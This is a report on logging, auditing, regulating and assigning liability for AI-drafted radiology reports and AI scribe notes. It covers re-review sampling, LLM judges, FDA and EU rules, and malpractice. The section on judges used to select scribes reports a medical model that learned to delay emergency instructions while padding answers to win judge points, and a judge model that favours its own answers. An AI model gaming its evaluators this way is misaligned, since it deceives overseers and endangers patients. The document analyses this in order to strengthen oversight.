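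> You probably have pneumonia, an infection of the lung. Your tests suggest that it is mild, and most people with pneumonia this mild recover at home. You could stay in hospital instead, and we can talk about that if you live alone or feel unsafe going home. I recommend an antibiotic called doxycycline. Your record says that you are allergic to penicillin and take simvastatin, which doesn't mix well with another antibiotic we often use. Please tell me if either is wrong. Doxycycline can upset your stomach and make your skin burn more easily in the sun. Come back straight away if you become confused or more breathless, and call us if you are no better in three days. Your X-ray also shows a small spot in your left lung. It may be harmless, but it could be an early cancer, and an X-ray can't tell us which. I recommend a CT scan to find out more. A computer program wrote the first draft of this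 plan. I checked it, changed the antibiotic and added the scan.

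## What should be logged and audited once a system is in use?

A hospital should keep enough data to reconstruct how each signed report came about, and clinicians should regularly re-review a random sample of signed reports against their sources. Measures that take less effort, such as how much clinicians edit the drafts or how another AI model scores them, can help a hospital decide where to look, but both can improve while the reports get worse.

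### Reconstructing a signed report

Suppose that nobody spots the nodule in the 71-year-old's left lung, and a year later another hospital finds a tumour there. Investigators will want to know whether the draft mentioned the nodule, whether the radiologist deleted it, and whether the same software has failed other patients. They can't tell from the signed report alone. They need an audit trail, a dated record of each step from input to signature:

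| Logged item | What it can reveal | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the software received the right film, and the earlier one | The most sensitive data and the largest files. A link to the image archive is enough for X-rays, but recordings often have no archive. |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether errors began with an update | The vendor may not disclose them or announce changes. |
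| Draft as first shown | Whether the software or the clinician introduced an error | A false diagnosis that the clinician deleted stays in the log. |
| Sources shown | What evidence the reviewer had on her screen | She may not have opened or read them. |
| Edits | What the reviewer added, removed or left alone | Someone has to read them to tell style from substance. |
| Reviewer | Whether problems cluster in one team or shift | The log also monitors staff. |
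| Time spent | Reports signed within seconds | An open window doesn't prove that anyone was reading. |

The hospital has to store the full draft, because it may not be able to generate the same text again. Language models often choose words partly at random, and the vendor may have retired that version of the model. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) suggest that the record of an automated quality score include the model's name, the prompt, the random seed and the time, saved in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. The same fields would suit drafts.

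Imanov and colleagues add a hash for each file, a short code that changes if the file does. A hash takes almost no space and contains no readable patient data. It can show that a recording presented later is the original, but it can't restore a deleted one.

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* sensibly recommends linking what the clinician saw, what she did and what happened to the patient, without excessive data capture. For the nodule, that means connecting the draft and the signed report to the later CT scan, but not recording every mouse movement.

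### When the recording is gone

Scribe recordings are the hardest item to keep, since some products don't store them and, as O'Kane and colleagues report, guidance from England's health service recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients who have talked about an affair or an addiction, but it limits what an auditor can find. An auditor who has only the transcript can spot a fact missing from the note, but not a transcription error such as "ten minutes" for "sixteen hours". If the transcript is gone too, the auditor can only judge whether the note is plausible and ask the doctor and the patient what they remember.

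A clinician's own note isn't a reliable substitute for the recording either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and by their count every note had at least one material discrepancy.

A hospital could compromise by keeping a random sample of recordings for a few weeks, re-reviewing the notes made from them, then deleting the audio and keeping only the findings. The sample may not stay random if patients can refuse. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 81.6% of patients agreed to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. If patients consented to audits at the lower rate, an audit would miss nearly half of visits, probably including many of the most sensitive ones.

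### Four ways to check

The easiest check is the edit rate, the share of the draft that clinicians change, because software can log it for every report. A falling edit rate is as ambiguous as a rising acceptance rate, because it can mean better drafts, less careful reviewers, or easier cases.

A falling edit rate can mean that the software has improved or that reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. Hospitals can tell which only by checking both drafts and signed reports for errors. For example, the edit rate falls from 30% to 20% at two hypothetical hospitals. At the first, the share of drafts with a serious error falls from 6% to 3%, and the share of signed reports with one falls from 2% to 1%. The software has improved, and reviewers still catch two thirds of its serious errors. At the second, the share of drafts with a serious error stays at 6%, but the share of signed reports with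 one rises from 2% to 4%, so reviewers now catch only a third.

Those figures come from blinded re-review, in which a second clinician compares randomly chosen reports with their sources without knowing who signed them. She should go through the film or recording before reading the report, or she will probably miss the same omissions as the first reviewer. Including some reports written without AI gives the hospital a baseline. The hospital can also re-review extra high-risk cases, but should analyse them separately because they would distort the overall rate.

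Planted errors test reviewers directly. In live use, the hospital needs a safeguard that experiments with invented cases don't, such as software that reveals the planted error and blocks the signature before the report enters the record. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 42% to 75%. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual, which is good for patients but makes the test overstate their usual catch rate.

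Patients and the clinicians who use the reports can find errors that no comparison with a transcript would reveal, such as a drug that the patient showed but never named. But they mostly notice obvious mistakes, and the number of complaints doesn't give an error rate, since it can rise simply because complaining has become easier. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system for imaging software at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Staff who find an error file a ticket, the system ranks it by severity, and a team looks for the cause and tells the person who reported it when the problem is fixed. People are probably more willing to report errors if they hear back.

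### How many reports are enough?

If clinicians re-review 400 notes and find serious errors in six, the estimated error rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. The true rate could therefore be twice the estimate.

If the rate really doubled to 3%, a second sample of 400 would contain about 12 notes with serious errors. Twelve against six could easily be due to chance, and a comparison of two such samples would detect the doubling only about 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of notes needed in each period is roughly:

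n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.015 and p₂ = 0.03, n is about 1,530. At ten minutes per note, that is about 255 hours of clinicians' time in each period. A large hospital group could manage this once or twice a year, but a small practice would have to pool its results with others that use the same product.

A running total can give an earlier warning. In a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method also used to monitor surgeons, each re-reviewed note changes the total S by an amount w, and the total never falls below zero:

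new S = max(0, old S + w)

To detect a doubling from 1.5% to 3%, w is ln(0.03/0.015) = 0.69 for a note with a serious error and ln(0.97/0.985) = −0.015 for a note without one. One error therefore cancels out about 45 clean notes. If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 4, it would detect a doubling after about 600 notes on average, and false alarms would occur less than once in 10,000 notes. These figures assume the starting rate is known to be 1.5%, but a sample of 400 notes doesn't establish it that precisely.

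### Can a language model do the re-reviewing?

An LLM judge would make it practical to audit large samples. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians' (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). At that speed, a model could score 1,530 notes in a little over nine hours.

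Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight language models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, as judges of German clinical documents. In one test, experts compared pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. When the researchers replaced the expert panel with one of the best-performing judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the preferred summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 27% to 58%). Experts preferred the clinician's summary 84.6% of the time, while the judge chose it 66.3% of the time. Individual experts matched the panel's majority about 91% of the time, so ordinary disagreement among experts explains only part of the difference.

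In another test, the most sensitive judge missed 10% of the major or critical errors in letters to cancer patients but raised many false alarms. The least sensitive judge missed 87%.

Larger commercial models don't clearly solve the problem. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare AI systems' answers to clinicians' questions. The models generally agreed with specialists about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. Their average rank correlation with the specialists ranged from −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, to 0.47 for Gemini.

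Combining several judges didn't help there either, since the panel's correlation was −0.07. The choice of judges can also affect the result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested older open-weight models on non-clinical text and found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3 to 8 percentage points. Changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes.

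Omissions remain the biggest weakness. Fox and colleagues asked judges for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete. The judges flagged 40% to 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes. Their most sensitive practical method, a single-prompt version of their fact-by-fact checker, flagged 6.2% of the complete notes and 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so it missed nearly two thirds of them.

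As with VeriFact, the agreement rate can be high despite such misses when errors are rare. A hospital that uses a judge should have clinicians check a random sample of the notes the judge passes. If the judge passes 9,500 notes and clinicians find serious errors in 6 of a random 400, about 140 of the 9,500 probably contain one, though the true number could be from about 70 to 300.

### When the judge helps to choose the scribe

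The problem grows when a team uses the judge's scores to improve the software. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that the judge then becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure. In their example, a scribe leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't check for follow-up instructions, the note can still score well. A team that keeps the prompt with the best scores, or trains the scribe on those scores, may then keep the omission or make it more common.

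A example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The current scribe adds a fabrication to 5% of notes and leaves out an important fact in 10%, while a new version fabricates in 2% and omits in 16%. In this example, no note has both errors, and the judge catches 80% of fabrications, misses all omissions and raises no false alarms. It would flag 4% of the current version's notes and 1.6% of the new version's. The team would switch because fewer notes were flagged, but the share of faulty notes would rise from 15% to 18%.

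Some evidence suggests that training on a judge's scores can have this effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria that had not been part of the training. They cite no experiment that shows the same for omissions by a scribe, and none of this research measured harm to patients.

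They propose an independent clinical test of every judge-driven change. The team first fixes the judge's exact version and instructions and sets the criteria for success. Clinicians who had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version then compare it with the old one on a sealed set of cases that nobody used in development. They don't know which version produced each note or how the judge scored it. Riskier changes also need a trial in real use, with a rule for when to go back to the old version.

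In the invented example, this safeguard could work only if the test were large enough. If clinicians checked 50 notes from each version and found every omission, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 16%. For an 80% chance, they would need about 490 notes from each version, or about 1,060 if they found only half of the omissions, as human reviewers did in one of the experiments. Using the same consultations for both versions would probably reduce these numbers somewhat. So would limiting the test to one question with a clear answer, such as whether the note kept the emergency instruction, because reviewers would miss less.

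The cases also have to stay sealed. If a test wrongly passes a useless change 5% of the time, and a team tries ten such changes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the release decision separate from the cases used to choose between versions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their requirements are feasible or beneficial. The requirements seem worthwhile for a scribe that writes thousands of notes a week, but hard to justify when the only change is to a heading's font.

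### What have audit programmes found?

*The medical algorithmic audit*, an earlier framework by Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), treats an audit as a search for the kinds of cases where software fails. It recommends looking for patterns in the errors, testing subgroups of patients, and deliberately trying to make the system fail. Some of the same researchers audited software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. At the threshold chosen in advance, the software detected a smaller share of fractures than before, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a repost of a journal article. The researchers also found conditions in which it failed repeatedly. They ran this audit before clinical use, but a hospital can repeat the method whenever the vendor updates the software.

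The largest shared effort is Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology (2024) launched to compare imaging software across hospitals. Hospitals submit the software's results and the radiologists' reports, with patients' names removed. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry counts how often they match the software's output. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were participating fully.

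The registry covers findings such as bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs, but not drafted reports. It would be hard to extend to drafts because it uses the signed report as the reference. If the software omits a nodule and the radiologist signs the draft unchanged, the draft matches the signed report and the registry records a success. A hospital would need later scans or blinded re-review to find the mistake. The college has described how the registry works but has not reported whether it has reduced errors.

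The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) advises hospitals to list every AI tool with its version, test each one locally, watch for declining performance and decide in advance when to stop using a tool.

The Mayo Clinic has published more concrete results. It monitors 17 imaging programs of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. They mostly outline organs or process images and don't draft reports. Staff receive alerts about technical failures every day, look at usage and changes in the images every week, and review each program once a year. Cook and colleagues describe several faults that this uncovered:

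- Two programs stopped running altogether. One no longer received images because someone had changed the label on a type of scan, and the other because of a change in the hospital's computer systems.
- A sudden rise in the number of accepted or rejected results came from one new user, who was responding to results from the wrong program.
- A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed. When it did, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do the work, compared with 19 minutes when they had its output to correct.

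All of these faults either showed up in the usage data or produced no output. But a program that outlines the wrong area completes its run normally, and Mayo relies on staff to notice the error. A drafting system that makes up a finding of "unchanged" would also look normal on a dashboard.

Hospitals may eventually be able to share such monitoring without sharing patients' data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, describes a system that tracks image quality, the pattern of the software's results and its agreement with radiologists across sites. They conclude that the system is feasible, but they tested it only in simulation.

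### Who should be independent of whom?

The clinician who re-reviews a report shouldn't be the one who signed it and shouldn't know what an LLM judge concluded. The judge should come from a different model family than the scribe. This reduces only one kind of bias, because different families can make the same mistakes. People who helped develop a new version shouldn't decide whether it is better.

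The hospital should choose which reports to audit so that the vendor can't pick its best results. Ontario's purchasing tests didn't prevent this. Excluding the vendor from audits entirely isn't practical, however, because it can't fix faults it doesn't know about, and Liu and colleagues describe auditing as a joint responsibility of users and developers. The hospital can keep control of the selection and still inform the vendor by sharing the failed cases after each audit and using new cases for the next.

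Managers shouldn't use the results to rank individual clinicians. Thirty planted errors per person are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of them from one who catches 70%. Clinicians who fear for their jobs may also make needless edits or leave drafts open longer to look thorough, which would make the time and edit logs less useful.

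## What does the law require, and who answers for an error?

In the United States and the European Union, software that writes a report from a scan is a medical device, and a company needs authorisation before selling it. In the US, software that works only from the written record can often avoid this requirement. The clinician who signs a report usually answers for its contents, even if software drafted it, and vendors' contracts tend to leave that responsibility with the clinician.

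### The FDA's test

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. Under a 2016 statute, it has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
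4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A program that drafts an X-ray report fails the first condition, so the other three can't save it. For other drafts, small differences in what the software does can change the result:

| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Describes a scan by analysing the image | Device |
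| Summarises a radiologist's own findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Recommends one antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same, if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Lists treatment options from the record and guidelines | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
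| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Gives recommendations directly to patients | Device |

The invented pneumonia plan shows how hard these conditions are to apply. The program used the signed report, not the film, so it meets the first condition. But it recommended only clarithromycin when doxycycline was also suitable, so its vendor may not be able to rely on the exception for cases with only one appropriate option. The patient was also in an emergency department, and the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice when making critical, time-sensitive decisions. According to a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

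The FDA recommends that the vendor meet the fourth condition by stating the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how representative their data were. Clinicians asked for similar information in interviews. The software should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing input. The invented plan instead treated an unreported urea result as normal.

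The condition is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what the vendor intends the software to make possible, not how well clinicians review its advice. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch. The physicians in Chanda's study could read the passages behind the advice but still followed some of the wrong advice. If software meets all four conditions, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, so a hospital has to judge for itself whether the explanation is adequate.

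### Which radiology drafters have authorisation?

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that a2z-Drafter had been certified under the EU Medical Device Regulation. The software detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults. It is in Class IIb, the regulation's second-highest risk class, which for diagnostic software covers cases where a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health. A notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices, issued the certificate.

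According to the company, the developers tested each finding against criteria set in advance. The software produces a list of findings, which the hospital's reporting system can use to prepare the text. A hospital should therefore ask which program writes the sentences and whether anyone has tested the two programs together. Even if a certified detector correctly reports an opacity, another program could add the word "unchanged".

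In the US, a2z-Drafter isn't cleared or commercially available. Two competitors hold Breakthrough designations, which give a company earlier and more frequent contact with FDA reviewers and priority in the queue, but don't allow it to sell the product:

- Aidoc received one in June 2026 for First Read, its chest X-ray drafter. First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but the designation covers only four life-threatening findings.
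- Harrison.ai received one in November 2026 for software that drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history.

Both products are for investigational use only. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), the company's announcement, notes that only 16% of devices with Breakthrough designation have received marketing authorisation. Harrison.ai has obtained authorisation for two of its four designated devices.

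A buyer also has to check which product an authorisation covers. Aidoc and a2z both have FDA-cleared software that sorts abdominal CT scans by urgency, so either can truthfully say it makes FDA-cleared AI while its drafting software has no clearance. Northwestern built its own drafting system, and it is less settled how far the FDA's rules apply to software that a hospital makes for its own use.

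### The EU's AI Act

A device that uses AI and needs a notified body's assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The developer will have to properly manage the system's data and testing, enable it to log events, and give hospitals instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by interpreting, disregarding or overriding its output. It also mentions automation bias by name. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

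None of these duties applies to drafting software yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the version of a2z-Drafter certified in 2026 might never have to comply. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising the device rules so that most of these duties would not apply directly to medical devices.

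Patients may expect more from the Act's right to an explanation than it will give them. Article 86 lets a person ask for the role that an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects her, but it covers only a separate list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A drafting program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list. The patient with the missed nodule would therefore have no right under this article to learn why the software left it out. (If the software also put her scan at the back of the queue, her lawyer might argue that this was triage.)

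### Scribes in the United Kingdom

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that England's health service uses 27 AI scribes, but the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, has not classified such products as medical devices. As of late August 2026, nobody had to show the regulator that a scribe was safe and effective before doctors used it.

NHS England's 2025 guidance for purchasers was stricter. It advised that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations would probably qualify as a medical device, and told hospitals and practices to look for at least Class I registration. This registration would add little protection, because manufacturers assess most Class I devices themselves.

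Patients have had to find errors made by AI scribes. Stanciuc describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These cases show that some errors get past the doctor's review, but they don't show how often scribes make such errors.

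AI scribes include only parts of a conversation in the note, and the next doctor may prescribe based on that note. The argument for leaving scribes unregulated is that they only record what people say, which was reasonable for dictation software but is less convincing for software that leaves things out.

### What must vendors disclose about a model?

The US is withdrawing its main disclosure rule for predictive tools in health record software. From January 2025, the rule required makers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to open, from within the software, a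 plain-language description that covered uses outside the tool's scope.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished these duties in a rule called HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December. The rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC's reason was that developers reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

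That is plausible, since the clinicians Mingels interviewed didn't expect busy colleagues to read beyond a brief summary. But a hospital committee needs the details to decide whether to buy a tool, even if no doctor opens them on a ward. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet tools themselves. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

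Hospitals can still demand the same information in a contract. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the abolished requirements will depend on contracts and advises providers to review theirs. A large hospital group can refuse to buy until it sees the test results, but a four-doctor practice probably can't.

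The change affects radiology less than it affects tools inside the record system, such as those that predict a patient's risk of sepsis. The old rule covered only tools supplied by the maker of the record software, so it never applied to a tool for drafting radiology reports bought from another company.

### Who has to tell the patient?

No general US federal law requires a doctor to tell a patient that AI drafted a document, but some states have passed disclosure laws. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when hospitals, clinics or doctors' offices use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

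The law also exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, so a hospital whose doctors approve every reply doesn't have to label any of them. Encouraging review is sensible if it catches errors, but the law doesn't require the clinician to find them. The wrong replies that physicians in Biro's study read and sent wouldn't have needed a label under this law.

Texas has no such exemption in its law on diagnosis. Since September 2025, practitioners there who use AI for diagnostic purposes have had to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Patients do not learn from this disclosure which sentences the AI wrote or whether it made a mistake.

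Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. This duty wouldn't normally cover a report that a radiologist signs and sends, because the reader isn't dealing directly with the AI.

### What signing implies

When a radiologist signs a draft, she adopts it as her own report. If a patient sues her for negligence in the US or UK, the court asks whether she took the care that a reasonably competent radiologist would have taken, and whether any failure to do so harmed the patient. It doesn't matter much that software wrote the draft. The announcement from a2z Radiology AI likewise says that the physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

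An error in a report is not automatically negligence. Careful radiologists miss some small nodules, and the law doesn't in principle require perfection. But jurors already know that the nodule became a tumour, so it looks obvious to them on the old film.

Courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) searched US decisions and had to draw most of their lessons from injuries involving older kinds of software. Experiments with mock jurors are therefore some of the best evidence on how a trial might go.

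Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. This is the share of participants who sided with the patient:

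| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Support for the patient was clearly higher when the radiologist had overlooked something the AI had found than when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had missed it too, support was about the same as without AI. But each group had about 130 people, so the true effect of a shared miss in the brain bleed case could be anything from an 18-point drop in support for the patient to a 6-point rise.

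Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the software's findings or all-clears are wrong, which tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist. A hospital that knows its software's false alarm rate may therefore be able to use that rate to defend a radiologist.

The participants read a summary and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The AI in the study detected abnormalities rather than drafting reports. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often patients would win, but the difference between the groups is probably real, because a patient's lawyer can easily argue to a jury that even the computer found the abnormality.

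For drafts, this evidence would come from the audit trail. If the draft for the 71-year-old had mentioned the nodule and the radiologist had deleted the sentence, the stored draft would be the patient's strongest evidence. A radiologist who knows this may leave doubtful findings in her reports to protect herself, and some patients will then have CT scans they don't need. A hospital may also be tempted to delete its drafts, which would make its audits much less useful.

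### What vendor contracts shift

Software contracts commonly state that the product doesn't replace professional judgement and that the customer is responsible for checking its output. They may also cap the vendor's liability or require the hospital to cover the vendor's legal costs. The patient isn't a party to the contract and can usually still sue either the hospital or the vendor, but the terms affect who pays in the end.

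Suppose a vendor's update makes its software miss more nodules, and the vendor doesn't tell the hospital. A patient wins $1 million from the hospital, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $100,000. (These numbers are invented.) Even if the update was entirely to blame, the hospital and its insurer would bear at least $900,000, and the vendor would have little financial reason to test its next update more carefully. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms before they buy.

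Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the vendor. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to show that the software was defective and harmed her, but not that the vendor was careless. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. A vendor can't use a contract to escape this liability to the patient. It is not yet clear whether a court would call software defective for missing one nodule if the vendor warned in the instructions that it misses some.

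### Errors that a reviewer can't realistically catch

Some researchers object that review duties make clinicians take the blame for errors they had little chance of finding. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that a clinician may be held responsible for a system's mistakes despite having little influence over how it works. The experiments on review give this objection considerable support, since most of the physicians in Biro's study missed each planted error. A contract that requires physicians to review the output doesn't make those errors easier to catch.

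The usual argument for holding the clinician responsible is that only she has both the patient and the source in front of her, and she doesn't have to sign. If she weren't responsible for errors, she would have less reason to check the report. The negligence standard should also protect her from impossible demands. She has to do only what a reasonable colleague would have done, so she has a defence if most competent doctors would have missed the error.

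That defence leaves an injured patient uncompensated if the doctor wasn't negligent and she can't prove a case against the vendor. It may also fail in practice, because more than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI and had missed a brain bleed.

The reply is convincing for the missed nodule, because the radiologist had the film at full resolution and reading it was her job before the software arrived. It is much less convincing for the scribe that recorded an aspirin allergy after an inaudible answer. If the hospital chose a product that deletes the recording, a doctor who signs the note that evening can check it only against her memory of a long clinic. The hospital also decides how many patients she sees and how much time she has for review. It is fairer for the hospital to answer for an error when the way it set up the work made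 a check impossible, and the vendor should answer for an error caused by an undisclosed update.

Courts in many US states can divide damages among several defendants in this way, but only if the patient's lawyers can show what each defendant did. The lawyers would need the audit trail, and the hospital or the vendor may hold much of it.
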